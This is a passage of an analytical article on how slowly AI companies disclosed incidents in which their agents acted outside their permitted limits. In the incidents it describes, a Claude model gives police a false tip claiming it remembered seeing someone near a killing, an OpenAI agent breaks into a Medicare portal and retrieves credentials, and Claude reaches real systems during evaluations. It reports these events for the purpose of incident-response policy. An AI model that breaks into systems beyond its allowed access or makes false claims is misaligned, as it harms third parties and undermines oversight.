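Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July while practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. Anthropic confirmed in its October report that the model had done this. The other dates come from the police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that, according to police, Anthropic told them it had discovered the tip on 28 September. Anthropic notified them on 7 October. A White House statement quoted by Ghaffary also says Anthropic found its incidents in late September. The 72-day figure is therefore right, but it excludes the nine days between Anthropic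 discovering the tip and notifying the police.

In the Australian case, the delay between the break-in and the notice was 83 days, not 84, whether counted in Australian or US time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts as 84 days. Documents tabled in Australia's parliament put the break-in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It was still 18 June in the United States, so the count of 84 apparently mixes two time zones.

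The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. In its public statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI also said that its review identified the activity in mid-August. OpenAI therefore knew for about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

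At 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed its warning to a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email. TechRadar sensibly advises possible victims to make themselves easy for AI laboratories to find, but a company reporting a break-in at a national health agency should also phone the agency.

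Anthropic moved faster in July. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, it began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents* says Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner had known of the faulty internet access until the week before its announcement. That fits the other dates, but it also means that the first of the three break-ins, in April, went unnoticed until July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a fourth break-in, from January, was not discovered until August.

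TechRadar's four-month figure for Google is an outsider's count that doesn't separate the time to detect from the time to notify.

Reporting deadlines would have shortened these delays less than better monitoring would have. Every deadline in the earlier table starts when the company learns of the incident, or at a similar point. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner. The Philadelphia police would have heard 6 days sooner, but Anthropic would still have taken 72 days to notice the tip.

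### Early warning or established facts

The best argument for an early warning is that the victim often doesn't know about the breach. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three companies Claude entered had not noticed. Australia hadn't noticed either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the country's investigation would also examine why government systems missed the breach. The flaw in the Medicare portal was still there in September, so anyone else could have used it during the four weeks OpenAI knew about it. By contrast, Anthropic's nine-day delay in Philadelphia probably did little damage, because the police website had already flagged the tip as spam.

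OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny notes that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its original reason had some merit, because a vague warning can send a security team searching through the wrong systems, and people will soon stop reading warnings from a company that reports every suspicion.

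Industry has made a more general case for waiting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST workshop slides about the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns against reporting timelines "that don't allow for thorough analysis." That warning concerns formal reports to government. The slides treat work with affected parties as part of incident response, which they say happens in real time once someone has identified an incident. The argument therefore gives a company some reason to delay its report to a regulator, but much less reason to delay telling a victim to change a password.

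The tabled emails show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would publicly announce the breach before the government was ready. A company can avoid this problem by warning the victim privately and agreeing on a publication date, as long as the date isn't repeatedly postponed.

The October practices call for voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA only after the mandatory ones. National Law Review's summary mentions no fixed deadline for warning a victim privately, so a company has to set its own. A reasonable limit would be one day after the company has good reason to believe that its agent entered someone else's system. The full account can follow when it is ready. Data-breach law, Article 73 and the EU code all allow an incomplete first report, so a company can warn early without committing itself to facts it hasn't checked.

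The Australian email shows why the first message should state what the sender doesn't know. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Four weeks of investigation had not been enough to establish this, and an agency that trusted the email might have left those credentials in use. OpenAI had already established that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, where passwords and keys are often stored. It could have told the agency in August to replace any credentials in those files. If the model had not seen them, the agency would only have changed a few passwords unnecessarily.
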